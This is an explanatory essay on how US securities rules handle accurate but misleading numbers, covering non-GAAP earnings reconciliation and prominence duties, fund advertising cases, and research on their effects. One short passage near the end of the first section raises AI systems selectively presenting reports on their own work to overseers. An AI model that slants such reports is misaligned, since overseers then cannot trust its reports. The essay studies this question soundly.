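# Regulating accurate but misleading numbers: non-GAAP measures, advertised fund returns and what they suggest for AI reports

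## How an accurate number can mislead

Under US securities law, a company or an investment manager can break the rules by publishing a number that follows its stated definition exactly but leaves investors with a false belief about something that matters to them. To address this problem, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the federal securities laws, has written one set of rules for the profit figures that companies devise for themselves and another for the investment returns that funds and their managers advertise.

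### A casino company and a very small fund

On October 25, 1999 Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, an operator of casinos in Atlantic City, announced that its quarterly net income had risen to $14.0 million, or $0.63 per share, from $5.3 million a year earlier. Analysts had expected $0.54 per share. The company stated openly that its figure left out a one-time charge of $81.4 million for closing the Trump World's Fair. It did not mention that the figure also contained a one-time gain. A restaurant tenant had given up its lease at the company's Taj Mahal casino and left behind improvements and other property worth $17.2 million. On its auditor's advice, and in line with accounting rules, the company had booked that sum as operating income. The SEC's *Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts, Inc* (2002), the order that settled the resulting case, gives the figures for a comparison:

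| | Third quarter 1998 | Third quarter 1999, as announced (charge out, gain in) | Third quarter 1999, charge and gain both out | Third quarter 1999, charge and gain both in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | $5.3 million | $14.0 million | $3.0 million | –$67.4 million |
| Per share | $0.24 | $0.63 | $0.14 | –$3.04 |

With both the gain and the charge excluded, profit and revenue had fallen since the previous year, and the company had missed the forecast by a wide margin. The release also credited management with wider operating margins, lower marketing costs and higher non-casino sales. The SEC called these claims "nominally true". Without the gain, margins had risen by 0.4%, marketing costs had fallen by about 1%, and non-casino sales at the Taj Mahal had grown by $300,000, less than 1%.

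Professional readers drew the wrong conclusion. Analysts at Deutsche Banc Alex Brown first attributed the $0.63 to better margins and raised their estimate for the year. Two days later they reported that roughly $0.47 of it came from an accounting gain, and they cut the estimate from a loss of $1.17 per share to a loss of $1.64. The share price rose 7.8% on the day of the announcement and fell about 6% on the day of the second report. The two reports are better evidence than the share price, since one-day moves in a $4 stock prove little by themselves. They show how the same analysts judged the same quarter before and after they knew about the gain.

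The false impression did not last long. The chief financial officer of Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts began telling analysts about the gain within hours. The company later said it had failed to "break out" one item and had promptly corrected this. It settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The Van Kampen Growth Fund returned 61.99% in 1996, ranking first in its category and beating the runner-up by 20 percentage points. According to the SEC's *Van Kampen Investment Advisory Corp. and Alan Sachtleben* (1999), the fund held only $200,000 to $380,000 for most of that year. Van Kampen and its affiliates supplied the money to build a track record they could later show the public. The fund bought only 100 to 400 shares in each of 31 "hot" initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public and the price jumps at once. These IPOs produced more than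 half of the fund's return.

Such purchases affect a tiny fund's return far more than a large one's. A $4,000 gain from one offering would add more than 1% to the return on $300,000, but less than 0.004% to the return on $110 million. Van Kampen opened the fund to the public on February 3, 1997. Within six weeks, its shareholders increased from 14 to 14,883 and it took in about $109 million. Its advertisement prominently displayed the 61.99% return and first-place ranking but did not mention the offerings, although the adviser's chief investment officer already had an internal study of their effect. The trade paper Financial Planning's *Industry Fears Advertising-Related Suits* described the SEC's complaint as one about "accurate but incomplete" information. Van Kampen, too, settled without admitting or denying the findings about its advertising.

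### Profits, funds and fees

American companies keep their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), a set of rules for what counts as revenue, what counts as a cost and when to record each. GAAP net income is what remains after subtracting all the costs those rules recognize. A non-GAAP measure is a financial figure that excludes amounts included in the most directly comparable GAAP figure, or includes amounts excluded from it. The $14.0 million was one such measure. Other common examples are "adjusted earnings" and EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). The definition does not cover unit sales or subscriber counts.

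Companies have a respectable reason to publish such measures. They often believe that GAAP does not fully capture the economic reality of their business, as the law firm Cooley explains. The cost of closing one casino is little help in predicting what the remaining casinos will earn next year, so an investor may want a figure without it. But the same reasoning applied to the restaurant gain, and Trump Hotels excluded only the cost, which made its results look better.

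A fund pools money from many investors, and an investment adviser manages it for a fee. Mutual funds continuously sell shares to the public, while private funds raise money from a narrower group. The return is the percentage an investment gains or loses over a period. Gross performance is the return before fees and expenses, and net performance is the return after them. Some funds also take a sales charge, or "load", when an investor buys. Van Kampen's 61.99% return did not subtract the load, so a buyer who had paid one would have earned less.

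### Four choices open to the presenter

The presenter of a number is whoever chooses and shows it, whether a company's management or a fund's adviser. In the release for its current rule on investment adviser advertising, the SEC (2021) observed that an adviser wants to attract investors and also controls the design, content, format, timing and placement of its advertisements. This freedom, or presenter discretion, consists of four choices.

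One choice that can make an accurate number misleading is what to include. Trump Hotels left a cost out of its earnings figure but kept a gain in. A fund manager reporting a return makes a similar choice when deciding whether to deduct fees or which investments to count.

The choice of period can also mislead. *Mutual Fund Performance Advertising* (Carey, 2001), by an SEC commissioner, describes a newspaper advertisement that showed an excellent one-year return for a fund in a sector that had just slumped. The return was calculated correctly, but the year it covered had ended two months earlier, before the slump. The fund's more current one-year return was negative.

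The presenter also chooses what to compare the number with. Analysts' forecasts for Trump Hotels covered only continuing operations, so they excluded one-time gains. The company's $0.63 included such a gain, so it was not comparable with the $0.54 forecast. The comparable figure was $0.14. Van Kampen's fund did rank first in its category, but the ranking did not show whether the fund would do as well at a hundred times the size.

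An accurate number can also mislead because of where it appears and how it is presented. Trump Hotels published its GAAP loss of $67.4 million in the financial data accompanying the release, but the text led with the $14.0 million. That quarter the company also switched to a shorter layout with a single revenue line for each casino. The old layout had a line for "other" revenue, where a reader would have seen the gain. The SEC did not find that the company switched layouts to hide the gain, and some competitors already used similar ones. Charts can mislead too. Financial Planning's *Regulators Press Funds on Ad Disclosure* reports that Kemper Distributors agreed to a $100,000 fine over allegedly misleading charts. One showed a long, steeply rising line with the words "you are here" at the bottom.

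### False, misleading and merely unflattering

Anyone with the records can detect a false number by recalculating it under the stated definition. If Trump Hotels had earned $0.50 per share before the charge and announced $0.63, for example, this check would have exposed the error. An accurate but misleading number passes the check because the arithmetic is right, but its context leads readers to reasonably conclude something false. Detecting that requires knowing what the presenter left out.

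Some numbers, such as the $0.14, are unflattering but leave a correct impression. The rules permit these, as well as flattering figures that a company has earned. The GAAP loss of $3.04 per share is also accurate and unflattering, but by itself it would be a poor guide to the next year's profits because it includes the one-time cost of closing the World's Fair. Regulators still treat GAAP figures as the baseline that presenters must show alongside their own figures. A baseline is useful because a fixed rule produces it, which leaves the presenter less room to choose, even if it isn't the most informative figure available.

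The legal standard for telling misleading statements from fair ones is much older than the rules on non-GAAP measures. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbid untrue statements of material fact. They also forbid omitting a material fact if the omission makes a statement misleading in the circumstances. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold.

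In the Trump Hotels order, the SEC found that naming a single one-time item as excluded implied that no other significant one remained. The release's comparison with forecasts and its talk of better operations strengthened that implication. The one-time gain left in the figure was material because without it, results would have declined and missed the forecast. The SEC also had to find that the company knew its release would mislead or was reckless about it. Labeling the figure "pro forma", the usual term at the time for earnings that departed from GAAP, would not have been a defense.

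### How the two sets of rules arose

The SEC had voiced concern about non-GAAP figures since 1973. Deloitte's *Overview and History of the SEC’s Guidance on Non-GAAP Measures and Metrics* recounts that they had spread widely in earnings announcements by the end of the 1990s, and that in December 2001 the agency reminded companies that the anti-fraud rules covered them. The Trump Hotels order followed six weeks later and was the SEC's first case over pro forma reporting, as CNN/Money's *SEC cites Trump Hotels* (2002) reported that day.

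Section 401(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, signed on July 30, 2002, directed the SEC to write rules for public disclosure of "pro forma financial information". The rules had to require that companies reconcile such figures with GAAP and that the disclosure not mislead. The SEC's *Conditions for Use of Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2003) created Regulation G, which took effect on March 28, 2003. It replaced the term "pro forma" with "non-GAAP financial measure" because other SEC rules already used "pro forma" in a different sense. A companion provision, Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, added stricter requirements for documents that companies file with the SEC.

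Investors at first could not compare one fund's advertisement with another's. The Los Angeles Times' *Rules Offer Some Help on Shopping for Funds* reported that funds, especially bond funds, had been using widely different formulas and accounting methods. These differed so much that the industry asked for extra time to rework its computer systems. The SEC had voted in January 1988 to require mutual funds that advertise performance to show standard returns over fixed periods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New Rules for Mutual Funds*.

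A separate rule governs advisers who advertise their own services. The SEC adopted the first version in 1961 and replaced it in December 2020 with the Marketing Rule, which covers communications to an adviser's clients and to investors in private funds. The Marketing Rule does not cover advertisements for mutual funds.

### Specific duties and a general ban

Rule 100(a) of Regulation G requires a company that publishes a non-GAAP measure to present the most directly comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which is a schedule of the differences between the two. More generally, under Rule 100(b), a company may not publish a non-GAAP measure that, together with the accompanying information and discussion, contains an untrue statement of a material fact or omits a material fact needed to keep the presentation from being misleading. FindLaw's *Regulation G and Item 10(e) of regulation S-K*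 calls Rule 100(b) the regulation's "own targeted anti-fraud provision".

The Trump Hotels figures show why requiring a reconciliation is not enough. A correct reconciliation would have been a single line, adding the $81.4 million charge to the $67.4 million loss to reach a profit of $14.0 million. It would have left out the restaurant gain, because a reconciliation lists only the differences between the GAAP figure and the company's own, and both included the gain. The release had already given the GAAP loss and named the charge, so a duty like Rule 100(a) would have added very little. Only a rule against misleading omissions would cover the failure to mention the gain.

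Specific duties have the advantage of being easy to check. Anyone can see whether a reconciliation is there without arguing about what a reasonable investor would have inferred.

The Marketing Rule likewise combines detailed requirements for advertised performance with seven general prohibitions, in paragraph (a), that apply to every advertisement. The prohibition most relevant to accurate numbers bars information "reasonably likely to cause an untrue or misleading implication or inference", as quoted by Troutman Pepper (2021). The other six cover untrue statements and misleading omissions, claims that the adviser cannot substantiate, benefits presented without a fair account of the risks, unbalanced selection of investment advice, unbalanced selection of performance results, and anything otherwise materially misleading. The 1961 rule, in the wording in force before the Marketing Rule (SEC,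 2007), ended its list of specific bans with a similar catch-all.

For mutual funds, the general ban comes from the ordinary anti-fraud rules, and it applies even to a presenter who has met every specific requirement. Carey's example was a Dreyfus fund whose first-year gain was helped by hot offerings. Financial Planning's *Dreyfus Settles IPO Dispute* puts that gain at 81.92%. The advertisements complied with Rule 482, the SEC's rule on mutual fund advertising, but the Commission still found them materially misleading. For companies, SEC staff likewise warn in their *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* answers that some measures mislead however fully a company explains them.

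Because of this breadth, a presenter can follow the detailed rules and still not know whether it has complied. After the Van Kampen case, one fund company, AIM, said it would withdraw performance figures from an advertisement once they differed significantly from recent results. But Thomas Pappas of NASD Regulation, quoted in Financial Planning's *SEC Plans More Guidance on Advertisements*, conceded that "significant" was a judgment call, because neither his organization nor the SEC had offered much guidance. Specific rules that settle more of these questions in advance reduce how often anyone has to make that judgment.

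AI systems now report on their own work to the people who oversee them, and the system or its developer makes the same four choices about what a report shows. For company profits and fund returns, regulators devised specific rules on how to show the numbers and a general ban on misleading presentation. Could the same two measures keep AI reports from misleading people?

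## Reconciling a company's own measure with the standard one

Rule 100(a) of the SEC's *Regulation G* requires a company to provide the comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation whenever it, or anyone acting on its behalf, publicly discloses material information that includes a non-GAAP measure. The reconciliation can be a schedule or any other clearly understandable form.

A ratio that a company computes only from GAAP figures and operating counts, such as revenue per hotel room, is not a non-GAAP measure, nor is a figure that GAAP or a government regulator requires. The rule does not apply to registered investment companies, so it does not cover the returns that mutual funds advertise. It also exempts some disclosures by foreign companies and some communications about mergers. Under Rule 102, neither complying with the rule nor breaching it by itself affects anyone's liability for fraud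 under Rule 10b-5.

A company must reconcile past results in numbers, but for forecasts it must give numbers only "to the extent available without unreasonable efforts". Suppose a company forecasts its adjusted earnings for next year. It already knows how much amortization it will record on the patents it owns, but it may not know which offices it will close. On the rule's wording, it should give the amortization and may leave the closures without a figure. This is sensible, since a made-up estimate would help nobody, but the reconciliation can then omit the items that later make the biggest difference between adjusted and standard earnings.

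### A worked reconciliation

Imagine a software company that lost $20 million last year under GAAP and announces adjusted earnings of $50 million. Its reconciliation looks like this:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| GAAP net loss | –20 |
| Add: stock-based pay | +45 |
| Add: restructuring costs | +15 |
| Add: amortization of intangible assets | +20 |
| Less: tax effect of the adjustments | –10 |
| **Adjusted earnings** | **50** |

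Stock-based pay is the value of the shares and options the company gave its employees. It uses no cash but leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company. Restructuring covers costs such as severance and closing offices. Amortization spreads the price of things like patents and customer lists over the years the company uses them. The tax line has the opposite sign because costs reduce a company's tax bill, so if the company removes $80 million of costs from its earnings, it should also remove the tax those costs saved.

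The right GAAP figure to compare with the $50 million, whether net loss or another, depends on what the company's measure is meant to capture. KPMG's handbook on the SEC rules (2026) sorts non-GAAP financial measures into performance measures and liquidity measures. A performance measure, such as adjusted earnings, adjusts a GAAP profit figure such as net income. A liquidity measure adjusts a GAAP cash flow figure. Free cash flow, for example, is typically cash from operating activities minus capital expenditures, so its natural baseline is cash from operating activities.

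The choice of baseline changes how large the adjustments look. Suppose the software company paid all its restructuring costs in cash during the year, and that only stock pay and amortization separated its profit from its cash flow. Its operations would then have brought in $45 million in cash. The company's $50 million figure is only $5 million above that, but $70 million above the net loss. Because the company presents the $50 million as earnings, it has to show the $70 million difference.

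The table lets readers reverse any adjustment they disagree with. An investor who considers stock pay an ordinary wage cost can subtract the $45 million again, which leaves $5 million before any change to the tax line. Companies adjust for different things, so an investor comparing two software companies can use their tables to put both figures on the same basis. Ashby, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade Later*, collected the individual adjustments in 550 quarterly reports from 2003 to 2023. In the second half of that period, more than a third of the reports excluded at least one item too unusual to have its own category.

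However, the investor can reverse the adjustment only approximately, because the company has put all its tax effects on one line. The investor's figure could be anywhere from $5 million, if none of the $10 million tax effect relates to stock pay, to $15 million, if all of it does. The $10 million is also only 12.5% of the $80 million in costs, compared with a federal corporate tax rate of 21%. At 21%, adjusted earnings would have been $43.2 million. There may be a good reason for the lower percentage, such as costs that the company cannot deduct, but the table doesn't give it.

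A reader also can't tell from one year's table whether the restructuring will happen again. If the company closes offices every year and spends about $15 million each time, the cost belongs to its normal business and $35 million (again before tax) is a better guide to next year. To check, the reader would have to find the reconciliations for earlier years and hope that the company had used the same labels. Even then, "restructuring" might include severance that any large employer pays in an ordinary year. And a one-time item included in both figures doesn't appear in the table, as the restaurant gain at Trump Hotels showed.

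### The case for allowing adjusted figures

Given these gaps, the SEC might have considered banning adjusted earnings from public announcements. The main argument against a ban is that GAAP earnings mix costs that will continue with costs that will not, and managers know better than outsiders which are which. If so, their adjusted figures should help investors predict a company's results and value its shares.

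*A Re-Examination of the "Informational" Role of Non-GAAP Earnings* (2025) is a recent test of this claim. The *Re-Examination* (2025) covers 31,366 company-quarters from 2003 to 2016, without financial companies or utilities. Its first test explains a company's share price three months after the end of the quarter:

share price = a + b × (book value per share) + c × (earnings per share) + controls

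Book value is the company's assets minus its debts, and the controls include its size and sales growth. The model accounted for 42.3% of the variation in share prices (the adjusted R²) with GAAP earnings and 50.6% with non-GAAP earnings. An extra dollar of GAAP earnings per share was associated with a share price $14.48 higher, and an extra dollar of non-GAAP earnings per share with a price $40.90 higher.

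The second test uses each earnings measure to predict results over the following four quarters. Each extra dollar of GAAP earnings was associated with $0.72 more operating income, compared with $2.51 for non-GAAP earnings. For operating cash flow, the figures were $1.66 and $6.07. The advantage of non-GAAP earnings held for large and small companies, and it persisted after the SEC staff issued more permissive guidance in 2010.

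These results are weaker support for non-GAAP earnings than they first appear. When the researchers tested non-GAAP earnings, they also entered the excluded amounts as a separate variable. GAAP earnings are non-GAAP earnings minus the net costs excluded, so the non-GAAP version of the test contained nearly all the information in the GAAP version, plus the split between the two parts. Its better fit is therefore unsurprising. The improvement does support publishing the split. An investor who sees both the $50 million of non-GAAP earnings and the $70 million of adjustments knows more than one who sees only the $20 million loss, and a reconciliation provides both figures.

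Christensen, Lewis-Western and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really know what we think we know about investors' reliance*, make a more general objection to comparisons of this kind. Since 2003, any company that discloses non-GAAP earnings has also had to disclose GAAP earnings, so nobody can observe how investors react to the adjusted figure alone. The two figures also overlap by 58% on average, so testing each one separately attributes to it some of the other's effect. In the paper's simulated data, one variable had a true effect of 1.1 and the other 0.8. Separate tests estimated the effects at 1.22 and 2.38, reversing their order.

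Christensen and colleagues propose narrower comparisons, which the software company can illustrate (ignoring tax). If it has an unexpected extra cost of $5 million and adds it back, its GAAP loss grows from $20 million to $25 million and its adjusted earnings stay at $50 million. If it doesn't add the cost back, its loss is still $25 million but its adjusted earnings fall to $45 million. If it has no new cost but adds back $5 million more of its existing ones, its loss stays at $20 million and its adjusted earnings rise to $55 million.

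Using share prices around earnings announcements from 2003 to 2020, Christensen and colleagues found that investors reacted much more strongly to items that companies left in their adjusted earnings than to items they excluded. Investors also reacted when companies merely reclassified items. For 81% of companies, there was no statistically significant difference between the response to a reclassified dollar and the response to a real dollar left in adjusted earnings, although tests on single companies can easily miss a difference. Christensen and colleagues interpret the weak reaction to excluded items as a sign that investors think the average company excludes the right things. That may be correct, but investors who accepted the company's labels without checking would react the same way.

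A better way to check the labels is to look at the company's later results. Researchers call an item persistent if its size this quarter helps predict those results. A truly one-time cost should have no persistence. Ashby and colleagues estimated that, in 2013–2023, each dollar of non-GAAP earnings was associated with $2.84 of operating earnings over the next four quarters, and each dollar of exclusions with $0.64. For operating cash flow, the figures were $2.56 and $0.27. So managers did mostly exclude the less persistent items, which supports allowing their figures. But the exclusions still helped predict later results, and an investor who ignored them would have made worse forecasts.

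Averages also hide the companies whose figures mislead. The *Re-Examination* opens with Groupon, which left material recurring expenses out of the profit measure it used for its 2011 initial public offering, until the SEC made it amend its filings. A reconciliation is also most useful to people who already know how to read one. Black, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *Has the Regulation of Non-GAAP Disclosures Influenced Managers' Use of Aggressive Earnings Exclusions?*, cite trading studies in which less sophisticated investors appeared likely to be misled by aggressive figures, and an experiment by Elliott (2006) in which managers' emphasis influenced nonprofessional investors.

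### What companies did after 2003

Most early studies found that companies published adjusted figures less often after the SEC acted. *SEC interventions and the frequency and usefulness of non-GAAP financial measures* (Marques, 2006) examined the quarterly earnings releases of large US companies in the S&P 500 index from 2001 to 2003. It found that non-GAAP measures of all kinds became less common after the SEC's warning of December 2001, and that the decline accelerated after Regulation G. Black and colleagues report that Entwistle, Feltham and Mbagwu (2006) found that companies excluded items less often and in smaller amounts. The proportion of S&P 500 companies reporting pro forma earnings fell from 77% in 2001 to 54% in 2003.

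Heflin and Hsu (2008) found a similar but more modest change. As *Market reaction to Non-GAAP Earnings around SEC regulation* recounts, they reported a small drop in the use of non-GAAP earnings, a narrower gap between those earnings and GAAP, and a small drop in the likelihood that companies would just meet or beat analysts' forecasts. They used earnings from I/B/E/S, a database that adjusts reported earnings in the way most analysts do, instead of collecting the companies' own figures. This makes a large sample possible, but in an earlier hand-collected sample, only about 65% of companies' figures matched the database exactly. About 60% of the companies that had been publishing non-GAAP earnings did not change their policy after Regulation G.

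Some of the figures that disappeared may have been useful, so a fall in frequency is not necessarily an improvement. Black and colleagues therefore looked for signs of aggressive adjustment. They searched newswires for earnings releases from 1998 to 2006 and ended up with 8,136 company-quarters, 2,797 from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and 5,339 from after it. In each, they compared the company's adjusted earnings with the analysts' version. If the company's figure was higher, its managers had excluded recurring costs that analysts thought should stay in. This happened in 21.3% of quarters before the Act and 17.1% after it.

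Their other sign of aggressive adjustment was a company meeting its forecast on its own figure but missing it on the analysts' version. The rate fell from 4.9% to 4.3%, which could be chance. The results were similar for companies that published adjusted earnings in both periods, so the improvement did not come only from the worst offenders ceasing to publish them. Companies may also have become better at labeling expenses in their favor. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay, in *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (2008), found signs that managers had moved recurring expenses into the "special" category.

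Disclosure worsened in one respect after Regulation G. In *The Disclosure of Non-GAAP Earnings Following Regulation G*, Baumker, Biggs and colleagues (2014) studied companies with one-time gains from legal settlements and insurance payments. The share of these companies that published an earnings-per-share figure excluding the gain fell from about 62% before the rule to 34% afterwards. Most (88.5%) still mentioned the gain in the announcement, but readers had to subtract it themselves.

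Rule 100(a) requires a reconciliation only when a company chooses to publish a non-GAAP measure, so a company whose GAAP earnings include a one-time gain from a settlement can report those earnings alone without one. The extra paperwork the new rule requires for every adjusted figure could explain part of the decline, but it does not explain why companies were less likely to exclude a gain when they had no one-time loss in the same quarter. Companies seem more willing to adjust their earnings when the adjustments make them look better, and Baumker and colleagues treat the pattern as some evidence of opportunism.

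It is even less clear whether investors read the figures differently. Marques found that SEC action had not changed how investors priced the gap between GAAP and non-GAAP measures. Heflin and Hsu found that share prices responded less to earnings surprises after the rule, while *Market reaction to Non-GAAP Earnings around SEC regulation* reports that they responded more. The studies used different samples and measured somewhat different responses, so they do not directly contradict each other, but together they do not firmly support the idea that reconciliation changed how the market values earnings.

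### Why the rule's own effect is hard to isolate

All of these studies compare companies before and after some date, and so much else happened around the same time that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one rule. The SEC's warning, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Regulation G followed one another within 16 months. Black and colleagues start their "after" period in July 2002 because they expected companies to react to the Act without waiting for the rule. Marques's results suggest that some had reacted even earlier. The accounting scandals of those years would have made managers and their lawyers more careful anyway.

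GAAP itself changed too. For financial years beginning after December 15, 2001, companies stopped amortizing goodwill, which is the amount they pay for another business beyond the value of its identifiable assets. They then no longer had this cost to add back to GAAP earnings. Among the S&P 500 releases, the number that adjusted for goodwill amortization fell from 76 in 2001 to 56 in 2002 and 17 in 2003. A researcher counting adjustments would record this drop as restraint by managers, even though it came from the change in GAAP.

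A change to the treatment of stock pay had the opposite effect. Many companies had disclosed stock pay only in a footnote until June 2005, when companies had to start deducting it from GAAP earnings. More companies then began to exclude it from their own measures. When Black and colleagues left out the quarters after this change, they still found some aggressive use of stock-pay exclusions, but several of their results weakened or disappeared.

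Economic growth also picked up from 2003, after a downturn in 2000–2002 that had given companies many charges to exclude and forecasts they struggled to meet. Researchers can control statistically for a company's size or debt, but to separate the effect of Regulation G from everything else, they would need a similar group of companies that the rule did not cover. Almost every US public company came under it on the same day.

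### The later rise in use

The initial decline did not last. Ashby and colleagues examined about 230,000 company-quarters from 2003 to 2023 and found that the proportion in which companies published non-GAAP earnings per share rose from between 20% and 30% in 2003 to a peak of more than half in 2015, then fell and settled at around 43%. In 2023, 58% of the larger half of companies published the measure, compared with 20% of the smaller half. Counts that include every kind of non-GAAP measure are higher. Christensen and colleagues cite a Center for Audit Quality survey in which 94% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one in 2020.

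The SEC designed Regulation G to make adjusted figures more transparent, not rarer, so this growth does not show that the rule failed. Its clear procedure may even have encouraged some companies to publish such figures. The change in what companies exclude is more worrying. In 2003, 68% of managers' adjusted figures left out recurring items, and by 2023, 89% did. The median size of all exclusions doubled from $0.11 per share in 2013 to $0.22 in 2023, mostly because recurring exclusions grew. The three adjustments in the software company's table are among the most common: amortization (in 38.5% of the reports that Ashby and colleagues checked by hand for the later period), restructuring (34.6%) and stock pay (34.3%).

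The excluded items have also become better predictors of future results, so they are harder to dismiss as irrelevant. Their persistence more than doubled between 2003–2012 and 2013–2023. More reassuringly, among cases in which managers or analysts published an adjusted figure, the share in which only managers did so fell from 13.6% to 5.4%. But analysts' own exclusions have become more persistent too, so their agreement with managers is a weaker sign of quality than it used to be.

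The persistence of exclusions peaked in 2015 and 2016. In 2016 the SEC staff tightened their guidance and announced they would write to companies whose figures looked misleading. Persistence then fell noticeably, even though the reconciliation requirement had not changed. It has since returned almost to its 2016 level.

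## Giving the standard number equal prominence

A correct reconciliation does little for someone who reads only the headline. The software company could announce its $50 million of adjusted earnings in large type at the top of a release and leave the $20 million loss for a table on the last page. Rule 100(a) would allow this, because it requires the GAAP figure but does not specify its placement. Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K requires a company to present the comparable GAAP figure "with equal or greater prominence"; Deloitte's *Appendix F — Regulation S-K, Item 10(e)* gives the full text. The Marketing Rule sets a similar test for returns after fees.

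### Which documents the duty covers

Item 10(e) applies to documents that companies file with the SEC, such as annual reports. Its prominence duty also applies to earnings releases that companies give the SEC on Form 8-K, the form for reporting significant news between regular reports. Regulation G covers much more, including spoken remarks. A chief executive who mentions adjusted earnings in a television interview therefore has to provide the GAAP figure but does not have to give it equal prominence.

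The boundary can be odd even for written documents, because the same figures can be acceptable in one document and break the rule in another. A free writing prospectus is a written offer of securities outside the formal prospectus. According to the SEC staff's published answers, Item 10(e) does not apply to one, even if the company files it, unless the company also makes it part of its registration statement or of a filing under the Securities Exchange Act.

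### What the SEC staff treat as too prominent

The securities lawyer Richard Parrino recounts in *Bringing order to non-GAAP financial measures* (2019) that the SEC explained little when it adopted the duty in 2003, and that nobody seems to have debated it. For the next 13 years, companies had to work out the SEC staff's views mainly from letters to individual companies. Many decided they could put the adjusted figure first if the GAAP figure immediately followed. On May 17, 2016, the staff rejected that reading in interpretation 102.10, which lists presentations they consider too prominent. They revised the list in December 2022.

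The table applies the current list to the software company, assuming that it had revenue of $400 million.

| | Too prominent | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Adjusted earnings, then net loss | Net loss, then adjusted earnings |
| Headline | Adjusted earnings only | Both, with the net loss first |
| Typeface | Adjusted earnings in bold, net loss in ordinary type | The same type for both |
| Adjectives | "Record" adjusted earnings, with no description of the loss | An equally prominent description of each, or of neither |
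| Charts | A chart of adjusted earnings only | An equally prominent chart of GAAP results as well |
| Ratios | Adjusted profit margin of 12.5% only | The GAAP margin of –5% as well |
| Discussion | An explanation of why adjusted earnings rose | A similar explanation of the net loss, at least as prominent |
| Reconciliation | From $50 million back to –$20 million | From –$20 million up to $50 million |

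The last line matters even though the two reconciliations contain the same numbers, because a table that begins with the $50 million presents it as the company's real result and the GAAP loss as a departure from it. The staff had objected to this order in letters before they added it to the list.

If a company's forecast relies on the exception for items it cannot reasonably estimate, such as the cost of next year's office closures, the company has to say so. It also has to state what the forecast leaves out and how much that is likely to matter, at least as prominently as it gives the forecast.

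For anything not on the list, the staff say prominence depends on the facts and circumstances, but they do not say which ones matter. Deloitte's *Presentation of Equal or Greater Prominence* advises companies to consider order, emphasis, style and the volume of disclosure. The staff's list is not law, but Parrino says most companies treat it as authoritative.

### Rewriting a headline

Suppose the software company's adjusted earnings rose from $40 million to $50 million while its net loss grew from $10 million to $20 million. It drafts this headline:

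> **Record adjusted earnings of $50 million, up 25%**

A compliant version would be:

> **Net loss of $20 million, up 100%; adjusted earnings of $50 million, up 25%**

The net loss has to appear because it is the GAAP figure most directly comparable with adjusted earnings, and it has to come first. It needs a percentage change because the adjusted figure has one. Both figures are in bold, so neither stands out. The company has dropped "record", but could have kept it if it had described the loss just as prominently, for instance as its largest in five years.

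The same duty would have required Trump Hotels to put its $67.4 million loss ahead of its $14.0 million profit, but that order would not have revealed the restaurant gain.

### The ADT case

The security company ADT headlined its earnings release for the first quarter of 2018 with a 7% rise in adjusted EBITDA. The highlights below gave adjusted EBITDA of $620 million, adjusted net income of $249 million (up 26%) and adjusted net income per share of $0.34 (up 10%), all without a GAAP equivalent. ADT had lost $157 million that quarter, compared with a loss of $141 million a year earlier. Dorsey & Whitney's *SEC Fines ADT Inc. $100k for Non-GAAP Disclosure in Earnings Releases* (2019) notes that ADT disclosed this in the second and sixth paragraphs. The headline of its previous release had also given growth in adjusted EBITDA and no GAAP figure.

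The SEC issued its order, *In the Matter of ADT Inc* (2018), on December 26, 2018. ADT agreed to pay $100,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's claims, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Sanctions ADT Over Non-GAAP Financial Measures in Earnings Releases*. The SEC charged a breach of its reporting rules and did not allege fraud. Unlike in the Trump Hotels case, it therefore did not need to find knowledge or recklessness, and the position of the numbers was enough to establish the breach.

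Parrino calls this the SEC's first action to enforce the prominence duty after the 2016 guidance. The SEC did not cite interpretation 102.10, but every presentation it objected to was on that interpretation's list. It also did not explain why it acted against ADT when it lets almost every other company promise to do better next time. Parrino suggests it may have mattered that ADT repeated the problem, did so in headlines and highlights, and omitted the GAAP figures from them. He drafts a compliant highlight: a net loss of $157 million, up 11%, followed by adjusted EBITDA of $620 million, up 7%. The penalty was about 0.04% of ADT's adjusted net income for that quarter, so any deterrent effect must have come mainly from the publicity.

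### Whether placement influences readers

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in *Are investors influenced by pro forma emphasis and reconciliations in earnings announcements?* (Elliott, 2006). Nonprofessional investors and professional analysts read announcements that differed in how strongly they emphasized pro forma earnings and in whether they included a numerical reconciliation. Emphasizing pro forma earnings influenced the nonprofessionals, but merely including those earnings did not. Elliott found that the effect seemed unintentional. The nonprofessionals had not concluded that the emphasized figure was more informative, so they may not have noticed that its position was influencing them.

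*Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases* (Bowen, Davis and Matsumoto, 2004) describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which a company's pro forma earnings were higher than its GAAP earnings. Nonprofessionals rated the company's past performance significantly higher when they saw the pro forma figure first.

A reconciliation weakened the effect of emphasis on nonprofessionals, which is a point in favor of Rule 100(a). It had the opposite effect on analysts, who considered pro forma earnings more reliable when they came with a reconciliation and relied on them more. Analysts have good reason to do so if they check the table and find only one-time costs, but not if they are reassured just because there is a table.

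Outside the laboratory, Bowen and colleagues studied 1,518 quarterly releases by 253 companies from the same three quarters of 2001 and 2002. They scored each earnings figure by where it first appeared: 5 for the headline, 4 for the first two paragraphs, 3 for further down, 2 for the financial statements only and 1 if it was missing. Companies gave more emphasis to whichever figure had improved since the year before. Those with a pro forma profit and a GAAP loss tended to emphasize the profit. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, they still found that companies gave a figure more prominence when it had improved.

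They also tested whether share prices responded more to figures in prominent positions. They ranked the releases by the change in earnings from the year before and by the share return over the three days around the announcement. When pro forma earnings were in the headline or the first two paragraphs, the return ranked 30 percentiles higher for the best earnings news than for the worst. When they were lower down, the difference was only 17 percentiles. The response to GAAP earnings did not differ by position to a statistically significant degree.

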